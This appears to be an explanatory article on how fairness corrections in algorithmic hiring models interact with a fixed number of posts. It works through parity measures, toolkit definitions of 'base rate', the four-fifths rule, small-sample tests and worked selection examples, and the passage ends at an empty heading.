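# Fairness Corrections in Algorithmic Hiring When the Number of Hires Is Fixed

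## How fairness corrections enter a hiring decision

Many employers use predictive models to score job applicants and decide whom a recruiter should look at. Such a model may approve one group, say men, more often than another. A fairness correction is any change to the model's data, training or outputs meant to reduce this difference. Computer scientists also call it "bias mitigation" or a "fairness intervention". Corrections often change how many people the model approves, in each group and in total. An employer with ten posts still has ten posts, so someone must cut the new list down, and that second cut can undo, preserve or worsen the correction's result.

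A field experiment on the recruitment platform micro1 gives an idea of how large the second cut can be. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, advertised a job for a junior frontend engineer and invited 25,536 applicants to an interview conducted by a language model. About a quarter completed it. The platform gave a pass label to the 287 people who met a fixed threshold: at least a mid-level rating on three technical skills and on soft skills, a proctoring score of 70 per cent or more, and two years of relevant experience. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, though in practice they concentrated on people who had passed. The hiring managers had 35 interview slots, so at least 252 of the applicants who passed did not get an interview with them.

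The experiment did not test a fairness correction. If a correction had raised the number of approved candidates from 287 to 350 by approving more women, the shortlist would still have held 35 names. The number of women on it would have depended on how the recruiter narrowed the 350 to 35.

### From application to offer

A model gives each application a score, usually an estimate of the person's chance of doing well in the job or at the next stage. Applicants whose scores meet a threshold form the pool. Recruiters draw a shortlist from the pool, a hiring manager interviews the people on it, and the employer makes offers. At some of these steps the number of people who move on depends on the quality of the applicants, and at others the employer sets it in advance.

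| Step | What sets the number | micro1 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Who applies (floats) | 25,536 |
| Score | Who completes the assessment (floats) | 6,403 |
| Threshold and pool | Who clears the bar (floats) | 287 |
| Shortlist | Interview slots (fixed) | 35 |
| Interview | Who satisfies the hiring manager (floats) | 19 passed |
| Offer | Posts and budget (fixed) | One advertised role |

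Capacity is the fixed number of interviews, posts or places, and it can also be expressed as a share of applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a Fortune 500 firm that receives about 200 applications per opening and rejects 95 per cent of them at the résumé review. That leaves roughly ten interviews, and one interview in ten ends in a hire. In the paper's model of the firm, a recruiter grants an interview when an applicant's score exceeds the cost of interviewing. This cost can vary with the number of slots, so the threshold rises when slots are scarce. For the micro1 label, the platform instead kept the threshold fixed and let the number of passes vary.

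Researchers divide hiring into stages but name them differently. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sourcing (building up a set of candidates), screening (choosing whom to interview), interviewing and selection. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) places interviews under selection and adds a fourth stage, evaluation, which comes after the hire, because records of performance and tenure feed into the next round of models. Algorithmic scoring belongs mostly to screening, and Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision. A correction to a screening model is therefore usually applied before at least one stage at which the number of people chosen is fixed.

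### Rates and definitions of fairness

This table illustrates the definitions with numbers for an invented employer. "Qualified" means that the outcome recorded in the data (the label) is favourable.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Approved by the model | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| Qualified and approved | 120 | 48 | 168 |

The label base rate is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is favourable. In this example, it is 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. The positive prediction rate is the share of a group that the model approves. It is 25 per cent for men, 15 per cent for women and 21 per cent for all applicants. Men are the advantaged group in this example because the uncorrected model approves them at a higher rate.

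Authors use "base rate" for both quantities. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) give a base rate of 23.93 per cent for Adult Income, a data set drawn from the 1994 US census. This is the share of people in the data with a high income. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) uses the same data among others, but its base rate is the share of people to whom the model gives a favourable outcome after the corrections have run. Its warning about adding a third correction when the number of favourable outcomes is fixed is based on a rise in this share. A reader who mistook this share for the label base rate would conclude that the applicants had become better qualified.

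Labels also reflect past hiring decisions. Li and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the likelihood that the firm would hire that person after an interview, and they observe the outcome only for people the firm interviewed. "Qualified" in such data means acceptable to this employer under its past standards, which may have been biased.

Three measures recur throughout the literature.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) defines it as equal positive prediction rates. In hiring, the model must invite the same percentage of women as of men. The invented employer could meet this requirement by approving 25 per cent of each group, for a pool of 250, or 15 per cent of each, for a pool of 150, because the definition does not restrict the size of the pool.

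**Equal opportunity** requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group, so a qualified woman must have the same chance of an invitation as a qualified man. The model above approves 67 per cent of qualified men and 60 per cent of qualified women, so it would have to approve five or six more qualified women.

**Precision** is the share of selected people who are labelled as qualified. If a recruiter interviews all 210 people in the pool, 168 of them, or 80 per cent, are qualified.

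These measures can conflict. To approve 25 per cent of women, the employer must add 40 women to the pool, but only 32 qualified women remain outside it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes two known objections to demographic parity. A model can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And where qualification rates differ between groups in the data, even a perfect model fails demographic parity, as would one that approved exactly the 180 qualified men and 80 qualified women here. The perfect model does satisfy equal opportunity, but that measure assumes the labels are correct, which is a serious weakness when they record an employer's earlier prejudices.

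All three measures also depend on the step at which they are calculated. A group's final selection rate is the share of its members who get a post or place after the cut to capacity. This rate can differ from the group's positive prediction rate in the pool.

### Where a correction can act

A correction can change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's outputs. The usual technical names are pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

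Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, designed a data correction that edits numerical features one at a time, preserving the order of people within each group on each feature. It finds each person's percentile within their own group, then replaces the values at that percentile in all groups with their median. In their illustration, which uses made-up test scores, women average 550 and men 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are at the same percentile of their groups, so both get 625. After the edit, the feature no longer reveals who is a woman. The correction leaves the labels unchanged, and employers who fear losing too much accuracy can apply it partially, using a setting between zero and one.

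An ordinary model then learns from the edited data, so the correction changes the scores. It can also change the within-group ranking, the order in which the trained model places members of one group, because the model combines many features and the edit moved each by a different amount. Goethals and colleagues compared rankings before and after this correction using a coefficient that equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On Adult Income, the coefficient was 0.73 among women and 0.76 among men; on Dutch census data, it was 0.99 for both groups. They used neural networks, so retraining rather than the edit may have caused some of the reshuffling.

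Training under a fairness constraint works differently. Agarwal and colleagues look for the model with the lowest error among those that respect a chosen limit on group differences. For demographic parity the limit reads

|P(approve | group) − P(approve)| ≤ c for every group,

where c is the gap the user will tolerate. The algorithm trains a model, checks which group breaks the limit, and raises a penalty on that violation. The penalty changes the weights of the training examples, so that mistakes on some people now cost more than mistakes on others, and in some cases it reverses the answer that the algorithm treats as right. Then it trains again. After many rounds it returns a mixture of the models, and each prediction comes from one model drawn at random from the mixture. The method needs to know people's groups during training but not when the employer uses the model.

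Each group's approval rate may be up to c above or below the overall rate, so the rates of two groups can differ by up to 2c. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of short descriptions of correction methods, makes this point about a related version of the algorithm. A limit of 0.02 therefore permits a gap of four percentage points. The constraint does not limit the overall rate, so the model could approve 10 per cent of all applicants or 40 per cent.

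Training corrections also change applicants' scores and therefore their order. But this method's guarantee covers only yes-or-no answers. An employer who wants a ranked list could count how many models in the mixture give each applicant a yes, but the top 35 on that list might not satisfy demographic parity.

Output corrections do not change the trained model. Reject option classification, for example, changes decisions close to the threshold, where the model is least certain. Ghai and colleagues describe a rule that accepts members of the disadvantaged group and rejects members of the advantaged group within a band around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a band of 0.05 on either side, a woman at 0.47 enters the pool and a man at 0.53 leaves it. The pool grows if the lower half of the band holds more women than the upper half holds men, and shrinks if it holds fewer. The scores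 stay at 0.47 and 0.53, which matters if a recruiter later sorts the pool by score.

Other output corrections set a separate threshold for each group, or flip decisions at random until the groups' error rates match. After random flips, the stored ranking looks unchanged, but the decisions no longer follow it. Goethals and colleagues object to this method because it can reject someone with a very high score and approve someone from the same group with a very low one.

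### The prediction model and the decision system around it

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that a prediction by itself is neither fair nor unfair. People gain or lose by decisions, and a decision usually depends on more than the prediction. Their main example is a bank. Let p be the probability that a customer repays, α the bank's profit if the customer does, β its loss if the customer defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by using the money elsewhere. Lending brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average, so the bank should lend when

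p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With a profit of 10, a loss of 20 and an alternative worth 1, the bar is 0.7. If the alternative improves to 4, the bar rises to 0.8, even though the model has not changed. A decision rule that treats two groups fairly at 0.7 may not do so at 0.8.

Hiring organisations split the work in the same way: a data scientist or an outside vendor builds the model, and managers decide how to use it. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude from this that corrections to data and training can secure a fair outcome only if the managers apply a decision rule that the modeller knew beforehand. They consider that condition unrealistic in many cases, so they lean towards output corrections, which act on the decision rule itself.

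Their examples of additional factors are interest rates and business strategy. Goethals and colleagues extend the argument to quotas and business rules, and they count the threshold as part of the decision logic. Interview slots, posts and salary budgets are also part of it. The bank's formula leaves them out because it judges each customer separately and lends to everyone above the threshold. An employer with 35 slots cannot take everyone above a threshold. Most corrections nevertheless target the model's own yes-or-no predictions, often at a default threshold of 0.5.

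Researchers sometimes knowingly ignore the fixed number of positions. Feldman and colleagues tested their data correction on the exam results of 118 firefighters who had sought promotion. Candidates needed a combined score of 70 per cent to be eligible, and promotions then went down the ranked list until the vacancies were filled. For simplicity, the experiment counted every eligible candidate as promoted. It therefore measured the correction's effect on the pool of eligible candidates, and the effect on actual promotions remains unknown.

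## Measuring group differences before and after a correction

To learn whether a correction still has an effect after the pool is cut to capacity, an analyst has to calculate the same rates for the pool and for the people finally selected, and keep both the rates and the gap between them.

### Rates, difference and ratio

The formula for the positive prediction rate is

rate of group = approved members of the group / applicants in the group.

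The same division for all applicants together gives the overall rate. This equals the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of applicants. For the invented employer, the overall rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 15% = 21%.

Two measures compare the groups:

parity difference = higher rate − lower rate = 25% − 15% = 10 percentage points

parity ratio = lower rate / higher rate = 15% / 25% = 0.6

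The same formulas apply after the cut to capacity, with final selection rates in place of positive prediction rates.

Software packages follow different conventions. AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, always subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's rate, so it would give −0.10 here. Its ratio likewise divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's. If a correction overshoots and women end up ahead, that ratio rises above 1, whereas dividing the lower rate by the higher still gives a number below 1 and does not show the reversal. For more than two groups, *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairness toolkit that can report either the average or the largest difference between groups. If three groups have rates of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the average difference is about 13 percentage points and the largest is 20.

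### Equal gaps from different corrections

Suppose the employer tries three corrections, and each one brings the parity difference down from 10 points to 2.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Overall rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 150 (25%) | 60 (15%) | 21.0% | 10 points | 0.60 |
| Approve more women | 150 (25%) | 92 (23%) | 24.2% | 2 points | 0.92 |
| Approve fewer men | 102 (17%) | 60 (15%) | 16.2% | 2 points | 0.88 |
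| Do some of each | 132 (22%) | 80 (20%) | 21.2% | 2 points | 0.91 |

Approving more women adds 32 women to the pool and removes no men. Approving fewer men removes 48 men without directly helping any women. If the employer does not have to shrink the pool, this second correction is levelling down, because the gap closes only by making one group worse off. The mixed correction barely changes the size of the pool but removes 18 men. The parity difference does not distinguish these outcomes, and the ratio differs only slightly between them.

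At minimum, the record should therefore include each group's rate and the overall rate, before and after the correction. Delaney and colleagues likewise advise data scientists to focus on each group's results, because this makes a low selection rate or poor precision in one group directly visible.

If a publication reports the parity difference between two groups but omits their rates, a reader can sometimes calculate them. The higher rate equals the overall rate plus the parity difference times the lower-rate group's share of applicants. For example, if the overall rate is 21%, the difference is 10 percentage points and the lower-rate group makes up 40% of applicants, the higher rate is 21% + 0.4 × 10 points = 25%. Subtracting the difference gives the lower rate, 15%. To calculate the rates before and after the correction, the reader needs the overall rate and the group sizes for both times.

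Group rates show only the net change in approvals. The 150 men the model approves after a correction might not be the same 150 it approved before, especially if the correction involved retraining. An analyst who has the individual decisions can count how many people in each group gained approval and how many lost it.

### The effect of capacity on the measures

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 90 posts, and a model approves 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The employer fills the posts by drawing lots among the 250 men and 200 women approved. Each of them has a one in five chance of a post, so on average the employer hires 50 men and 40 women, or 10 per cent of the male applicants and 8 per cent of the female applicants.

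| | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.8 |
| Posts | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0.8 |

The parity difference has shrunk to a fifth of its size, although no one has done anything to help women. Multiplying both rates by the same number multiplies their difference by that number but leaves their ratio unchanged. Real recruiters seldom choose at random, and selecting by score or judgement can also change the ratio. But any comparison of parity differences between a large pool and a small number of posts includes this effect of scale.

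Capacity also limits how large the difference can be. If equal numbers of men and women apply and an employer selects 2 per cent of all applicants, the largest possible gap is four percentage points, when 4 per cent of men and no women are selected. This result would satisfy the training constraint of Agarwal and colleagues with its limit set to 0.02, since each group's rate is within two points of the overall rate. A tolerance that looks strict for a model approving half of all applicants can therefore rule out nothing for a model that approves very few.

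For this reason, Delaney and colleagues reported the ratio when they enforced demographic parity under a range of limits on the overall selection rate. But they found that the ratio becomes unstable as the selection rate approaches zero. At low rates, both groups have few selected members, so adding one person changes the ratio more. If the groups are equally large, selecting one additional woman raises the ratio by less than 0.002 when 600 men are selected, but by 0.17 when six are.

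The ratio is undefined when a model approves nobody from the privileged group, because the formula divides by zero. By default, AIF360 returns 0 with a warning. A ratio of 0 normally means that the model approved nobody from the *unprivileged* group, so a script that ignores warnings could report the wrong group as having no approvals.

Accuracy, the share of all applicants whom the model classifies correctly, also stops being useful at low selection rates, and Delaney and colleagues replaced it with precision. The invented employer has 260 qualified applicants out of 1,000. If it selects 35 people, accuracy is 77.5 per cent when all of them are qualified and 70.5 per cent when none are. Precision is 100 per cent in the first case and 0 in the second.

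### Small numbers

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for ten posts. If six men and four women are hired, the selection rates are 12 and 8 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. Moving one post from a man to a woman gives a 5–5 split and raises the ratio to 1, with no possible value in between.

An exact test shows how much such a ratio can tell us. Put all 100 names in a hat and draw ten without regard to group. The probability that exactly k of them are men is

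C(50, k) × C(50, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the probabilities of all splits at least as unequal as the observed one, in either direction, gives the p-value of Fisher's exact test.

| Split | Rates | Ratio | Chance of a split at least this unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 10% and 10% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6–4 | 12% and 8% | 0.67 | 74% |
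| 7–3 | 14% and 6% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 8–2 | 16% and 4% | 0.25 | 9% |
| 9–1 | 18% and 2% | 0.11 | 1.6% |

A blind draw for ten posts produces a 6–4 split or a more uneven one about three times in four. The chance first falls below the conventional 5 per cent at 9–1. Because the split must be so uneven to reach that threshold, the test often misses real bias. If an employer gave each post to a man with a probability of two thirds, men would receive nine or ten of the ten posts only about one time in ten. A high p-value with so few hires is therefore not evidence that the process is fair.

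A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. For the ratio, the usual approximation works on the logarithm, whose standard error is

√(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n),

where a and b are the numbers selected from the two groups and m and n the numbers of applicants. With four of 50 women and six of 50 men selected, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.20 to 2.2. The data are compatible with women having a fifth of men's chances or more than twice their chances. With a hundred times as many people, the ratio is still 0.67 but the interval narrows to between 0.59 and 0.75. The approximation is rough for counts as low as four, and exact methods are preferable there.

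The change a correction makes on one fixed set of applicants is a count with no sampling error, but its effect on the next set is uncertain. Delaney and colleagues applied their tool to COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in the United States, and required a parity ratio above 0.975 on the training data. On the test data the ratio was only 0.74, up from 0.67 before the correction. The smallest racial group had 350 people in the test set, and they say this made most measures unstable and hard to enforce. The tool also had to infer each person's group, so the group's size may not fully explain the low ratio.

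Employers can collect more data by combining several hiring rounds, but this is risky when the rounds concern different jobs. Suppose an employer selects 20 per cent of applicants for one job, which attracts 80 men and 20 women, and 5 per cent for another, which attracts 20 men and 80 women. Within each job, men and women are selected at the same rate. Across both jobs, however, the employer selects 17 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.47. Delaney and colleagues discuss the best-known real case, admissions at Berkeley, where women and men had applied in different proportions to schools with very different acceptance rates. They describe a remedy, which is to calculate each group's rate at each school and then average these rates, weighting each school by its total number of applicants. In the two-job example, this gives 12.5 per cent for both sexes.

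### The four-fifths rule

Computer scientists often check a model against the four-fifths threshold in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful, according to the federal government's personnel office (OPM, 2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

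The rule's calculation compares the parity ratio with 0.8. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, which is below 0.8. The invented employer's uncorrected model has a ratio of 0.6, which is also below 0.8.

The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a sharp boundary. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant, as with the 6–4 split above. In such cases the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If an employer selects 500 of 5,000 men and 425 of 5,000 women, the ratio of 0.85 satisfies the rule,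 but a random draw would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. Recruitment can also distort the ratio, and the guidelines make an exception where a special programme has made the minority or female applicants atypical.

The difference between groups also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Suppose the invented employer corrects its model so that it approves 25 per cent of each group, which is 150 men and 100 women. A recruiter then chooses 25 of those men and 10 of those women for 35 interviews.

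| Stage | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 |
| Interviewed, out of those approved | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0.60 |
| Interviewed, out of all applicants | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.60 |

The model passes with a perfect score, but the whole process ends at the same ratio that the uncorrected model had. If women's selection rate is always the numerator, the ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 each pass the rule separately, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which fails. A later stage can also favour women enough to make up for an earlier one that disadvantaged them.

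Under the guidelines, the agencies first look at the total selection process for a job. If it shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. If it does not, the agencies will usually leave the components alone, with exceptions such as requirements that courts have found unrelated to the job. A vendor that tests only its own screening model therefore leaves out the rest of the process that the agencies look at first.

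The choice of denominator raises a similar problem. In the micro1 experiment, the 287 people who passed the assessment were 1.1 per cent of the people invited and 4.5 per cent of those who completed the interview. If women dropped out more often than men in a process like this, a ratio calculated on completed interviews would leave out the part of the gap due to dropout.

### What toolkits call the base rate

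The original base-rate function in AI Fairness 360 divides the number of favourable labels in a data set by the total number of labels, whatever their source. It returns the label base rate for the historical data, but the positive prediction rate for a copy in which the model's predictions have replaced the labels. Ghai and colleagues use "base rate" in the second sense. The toolkit uses the same function to calculate its parity difference and ratio for data sets, so the meaning of these measures also depends on whether the labels are historical or predicted.

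The function also counts weights instead of people. Some data corrections leave every label unchanged and give certain examples more weight in training. If the invented employer doubled the weight of its 80 qualified women, the function would count 160 favourable labels out of 480, and women's base rate would rise from 20 to 33 per cent even though no woman's record had changed.

Newer functions in AIF360 calculate the base rate and the selection rate separately. The base-rate function uses only the true labels, while the selection-rate function uses only predictions. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit also calculates its selection rate from predictions. Oracle uses "base rate" as another name for statistical parity and calculates it from predictions.

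| Function | What it counts | Result for women |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360 base rate (original), on historical data | Labels | 20% |
| AIF360 base rate (original), on model output | Predictions | 15% |
| AIF360 base rate (newer) | Labels | 20% |
| AIF360 selection rate (newer) | Predictions | 15% |
| Fairlearn selection rate | Predictions | 15% |
| Oracle "base rate" | Predictions | 15% |

The ratio function in AI Fairness 360, one of the newer functions, can still mislead because it accepts labels with or without predictions. For the invented employer, it returns 0.60 with predictions and 0.67, the ratio in the historical data, without them. An analyst who forgot to supply the corrected model's predictions would get the same 0.67 before and after the correction and might conclude that the correction had done nothing.

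### Gaps in the labels

The invented employer's records label 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women as qualified, and a model trained to reproduce those records is likely to learn this gap. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67 in the labels and 0.60 in the predictions, so the model has widened the gap in relative terms.

An auditor cannot tell from the gap alone why the outcomes differ. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, point out that when an employer hires disproportionately many men, the reason may be a difference in skills that the auditor cannot assess. They warn that some common measures count such differences as bias in the algorithm. Fabris and colleagues, however, describe how stereotypes and closeness to managers affect the ratings later used as labels, which makes the errors in hiring data larger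 for some groups than for others.

One of the LinkedIn algorithms that Yu and Saint-Jacques audited notifies members about new jobs. Its label is highest when a notified member applies and the application then gets a recruiter's attention. The label therefore depends on how well the member fits the job, whether they chose to apply, and how recruiters treat people like them. A lower average label for women could come from any of these.

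Positive prediction rates avoid part of this problem. The online chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that demographic parity depends on predictions and group membership, not on the labels. An analyst can therefore compare approval rates before and after a correction even when the labels are unreliable. Precision and equal opportunity do depend on the labels, so labelling errors can distort them. Suppose that 30 per cent of women were qualified, the same share as men, and that past managers had wrongly rejected a third of the qualified women. The records would then label 40 of the 120 qualified women as unqualified. The model approves 48 women with a favourable label and 12 without one, so it approves between 48 and 60 of the 120, or 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of qualified men. The gap in equal opportunity is 7 points according to the records, but the true gap would be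 between 17 and 27 points.

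## What theory says when the number of posts is fixed

Suppose an employer fills m posts from two groups of applicants, A and B, of sizes n_A and n_B. The final selection rates x_A and x_B must then satisfy

n_A x_A + n_B x_B = m.

If the number of posts, m, stays the same, one group can gain a post only if the other loses one. When the groups are the same size, raising women's hiring rate by one percentage point lowers men's by one point. With 600 men and 400 women, a one-point rise for women takes four posts, which lowers men's rate by two thirds of a point. This limit doesn't apply to the pool, where an employer can approve more women without rejecting any men.

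*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) plots this exchange at overall selection rates of 25, 60 and 80 per cent. The parameter α sets how much weight the decision maker puts on fairness relative to total benefit. As α increases, the protected group's selection rate rises and the other group's falls.

Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can enforce fairness by maximising the lower of two groups' selection rates under a hard limit on the overall rate. With the total fixed, moving a place from the group with the higher rate to the other group raises the lower rate, so the best solution is demographic parity, where the two rates are equal. In the same way, maximising the lower selection rate among qualified applicants leads to equal opportunity.

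A fixed total also makes quality easier to measure. If Q of 1,000 applicants are qualified and t of the 100 hires are qualified, then precision is t/100, the share of qualified applicants who get a post is t/Q, and accuracy is (900 − Q + 2t)/1,000. All three rise with t, so they rank different selections in the same order. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove this equivalence for most standard measures. Counting the qualified hires is therefore enough to compare two ways of filling the same posts.

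### Three ways of cutting the same pool

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 posts. A model approves 46 per cent of the men and 34 per cent of the women, which makes a pool of 400. After a correction, it approves 50 per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women, which makes a pool of 470. These rates are adapted from an experiment by Ghai and colleagues. Assume the correction removes nobody from the pool and adds 20 men and 50 women who scored below the original threshold.

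If the employer draws 100 names at random, each person in the original pool has a 25 per cent chance of a post, and the expected split is 57.5 men to 42.5 women. In the larger pool, the chance is 21.3 per cent and the expected split is 53.2 men to 46.8 women. The parity ratio among expected hires rises from 0.74 to 0.88, as it does in the pool, because a lottery leaves the ratio unchanged.

Men lose posts here even though the model now approves more men. Women as a group gain posts, but only the 50 newly approved women benefit, and together they can expect 10.6 posts. The 170 women in the original pool could together expect 42.5 posts before the correction and only 36.2 after it.

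These figures are averages. The number of men in a single draw typically differs from the average by about four, which is as large as the correction's effect. If the employer made one draw from each pool, the draw from the corrected pool would contain more men than the draw from the uncorrected pool about one time in five.

The result is different if the employer hires the 100 people with the highest scores and the correction does not change their scores. The original model approved the 400 highest scorers, so everyone the correction added ranks below 400th. The employer therefore hires the same 100 people as it would have without the correction.

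The number of women among those 100 depends on how the scores are distributed, as well as on the approval rates. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, approval rates of 46 and 34 per cent mean that the men's average is about 0.31 standard deviations higher. The top 100 then contains about 63 men and 37 women, a ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the pool. The ratio is lower because the same difference in averages produces a larger relative gap near the top of the scale than near the middle.

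Reject option classification would also fail here, because swapping people ranked near 400 cannot change the top 100. A correction to the data or the training might work, because it can move people into or out of the top 100.

Finally, the employer can reserve posts by group. If it sets aside 50 for men and 50 for women and takes the highest scorers in each group, it gets a 50–50 split from either pool. The original pool already held 170 women, so the correction adds nothing. A weaker version guarantees only a minimum ratio γ between the two selection rates. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, show that this requires at least

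mγn_A / (n_B + γn_A)

posts for group A, and the same with the letters exchanged for group B. For the four-fifths ratio, 100 posts and equal groups, the formula gives 44.4, so each group needs at least 45 posts. The employer fills the other ten from the best remaining candidates. Compared with the ranking by score above, this moves eight posts from men to women, and it can cost at most eight qualified hires. Whether the law permits it is a separate matter.

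| Cut to 100 posts | Men–women, pool of 400 | Men–women, pool of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery (expected) | 57.5–42.5 | 53.2–46.8 |
| Highest unchanged scores (bell-curve case) | 63–37 | 63–37 |
| 50 posts reserved for each group | 50–50 | 50–50 |

Recruiters who use their own judgement can produce splits that match none of these rows.

### A pool smaller than the number of posts

A correction can also approve too few people. Suppose a stricter model approves 60 men and 40 women for the 100 posts, and a correction narrows the gap by rejecting the 15 lowest-scoring men. That leaves 45 men and 40 women, so 15 posts are empty.

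If the employer leaves the 15 posts empty, the selection rates are 9 per cent for men and 8 per cent for women. This is levelling down, because 15 men lose a post and no woman gains one. If the employer instead fills the posts with the highest scorers among the rejected applicants, it picks the same 15 men, and the split between men and women returns to 60–40. A lottery among all 915 rejected applicants would give an expected split of about 52–48. To reach equal rates, the employer would have to choose five men and ten women.

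Whoever fills the remaining posts therefore still makes the decisive choice after the correction. An employer that records only the model's parity difference would report the same fall, from four points to one, in all of these cases.

### When a larger pool is a worse pool

In the earlier example, the pool grew from 400 to 470 people. If 60 per cent of the original 400 are qualified (240 people) and 30 per cent of the 70 added people are (21), the new pool has 261 qualified people out of 470, or 55.5 per cent. A lottery for 100 posts would then yield an average of 55.5 qualified hires, compared with 60 from the original pool.

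In general, if N people with a qualified share q are joined by n people with a qualified share r, the share in the pool changes by

n/(N + n) × (r − q).

Here the change is 70/470 × (−30 points), or about −4.5 points. The pool gets worse only if the added people are less likely to be qualified than those already in it. This is likely when a correction lowers the threshold on a good score, but unlikely when the original score undervalued one group.

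The loss also depends on how the employer chooses 100 people from the pool. An employer that hires the top 100 by the unchanged score hires the same people and loses nothing. An employer whose interviews reliably identify qualified people can also fill all 100 posts with them, since both pools contain more than enough. However, if it calls people in random order, it would need about 166 interviews to find 100 qualified people in the original pool and about 180 in the larger one.

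The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. Suppose past managers wrongly rejected half of the qualified people among those the correction added. The records would show 21 qualified people out of 70 when there were really 42, or 60 per cent, the same share as in the original pool. The apparent loss of 4.5 qualified hires would then come from errors in the records. If the managers were biased against women, that bias probably also affected the labels of the 170 women already in the pool, so an analyst would have to re-estimate both shares.

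### Unequal information about two groups

Even with accurate labels, a model may predict well for one group and poorly for another, for instance because its training data included few applicants from the second. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives an example with 12,000 applicants for 500 college places. The majority group has 10,000 applicants. The model gives 1,000 of them a 90 per cent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 per cent chance. The minority group has 2,000 applicants, and the model gives each of them a 10 per cent chance because it cannot distinguish between them.

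These scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that they match the real frequencies. About 10 per cent of the minority applicants, or 200 people, are qualified. But if the college ranks everyone by score, 1,000 majority applicants come before the first minority applicant, so all 500 places go to the majority.

Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of selection. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that, when capacity is fixed, meeting this requirement can greatly reduce the number of qualified people selected. Suppose the college in the example must fill its 500 places using the scores alone. A place given to one of the 1,000 strong majority applicants produces 0.9 qualified students on average, and a place given to a minority applicant produces 0.1. To admit the same share of qualified applicants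 from each group, the college must give most of its places to minority applicants.

| Rule | Majority places | Minority places | Expected qualified students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 500 | 0 | 450 |
| Demographic parity | 417 | 83 | 383 |
| Equal opportunity | 177 | 323 | 192 |

Under equal opportunity, about 16 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group get a place. The college admits fewer than half as many qualified students as it would if it selected by score, and the minority, a sixth of the applicants, gets nearly two thirds of the places. Equal opportunity is the more demanding requirement here, although computer scientists often regard it as less demanding than demographic parity. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that when two groups have the same label base rate and the model identifies more high-scoring people in one of them, equal opportunity gives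 the other group a selection rate at least as high.

An extreme example shows that equal opportunity can reduce the expected number of qualified hires by any factor. Suppose two groups of 50,000 applicants, each with 500 qualified people, compete for 100 posts. The model identifies every qualified person in group A but gives everyone in group B a 1 per cent chance of being qualified. If the employer hires by score, all 100 hires are qualified people from group A. Equal opportunity requires equal numbers of qualified hires from each group, so about one post goes to group A and 99 go to group B, and only about two of the 100 hires are qualified. If only one applicant in 1,000 were qualified, and both groups were ten times as large, the expected number of qualified hires would be about 0.2.

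### Rules with a limited cost

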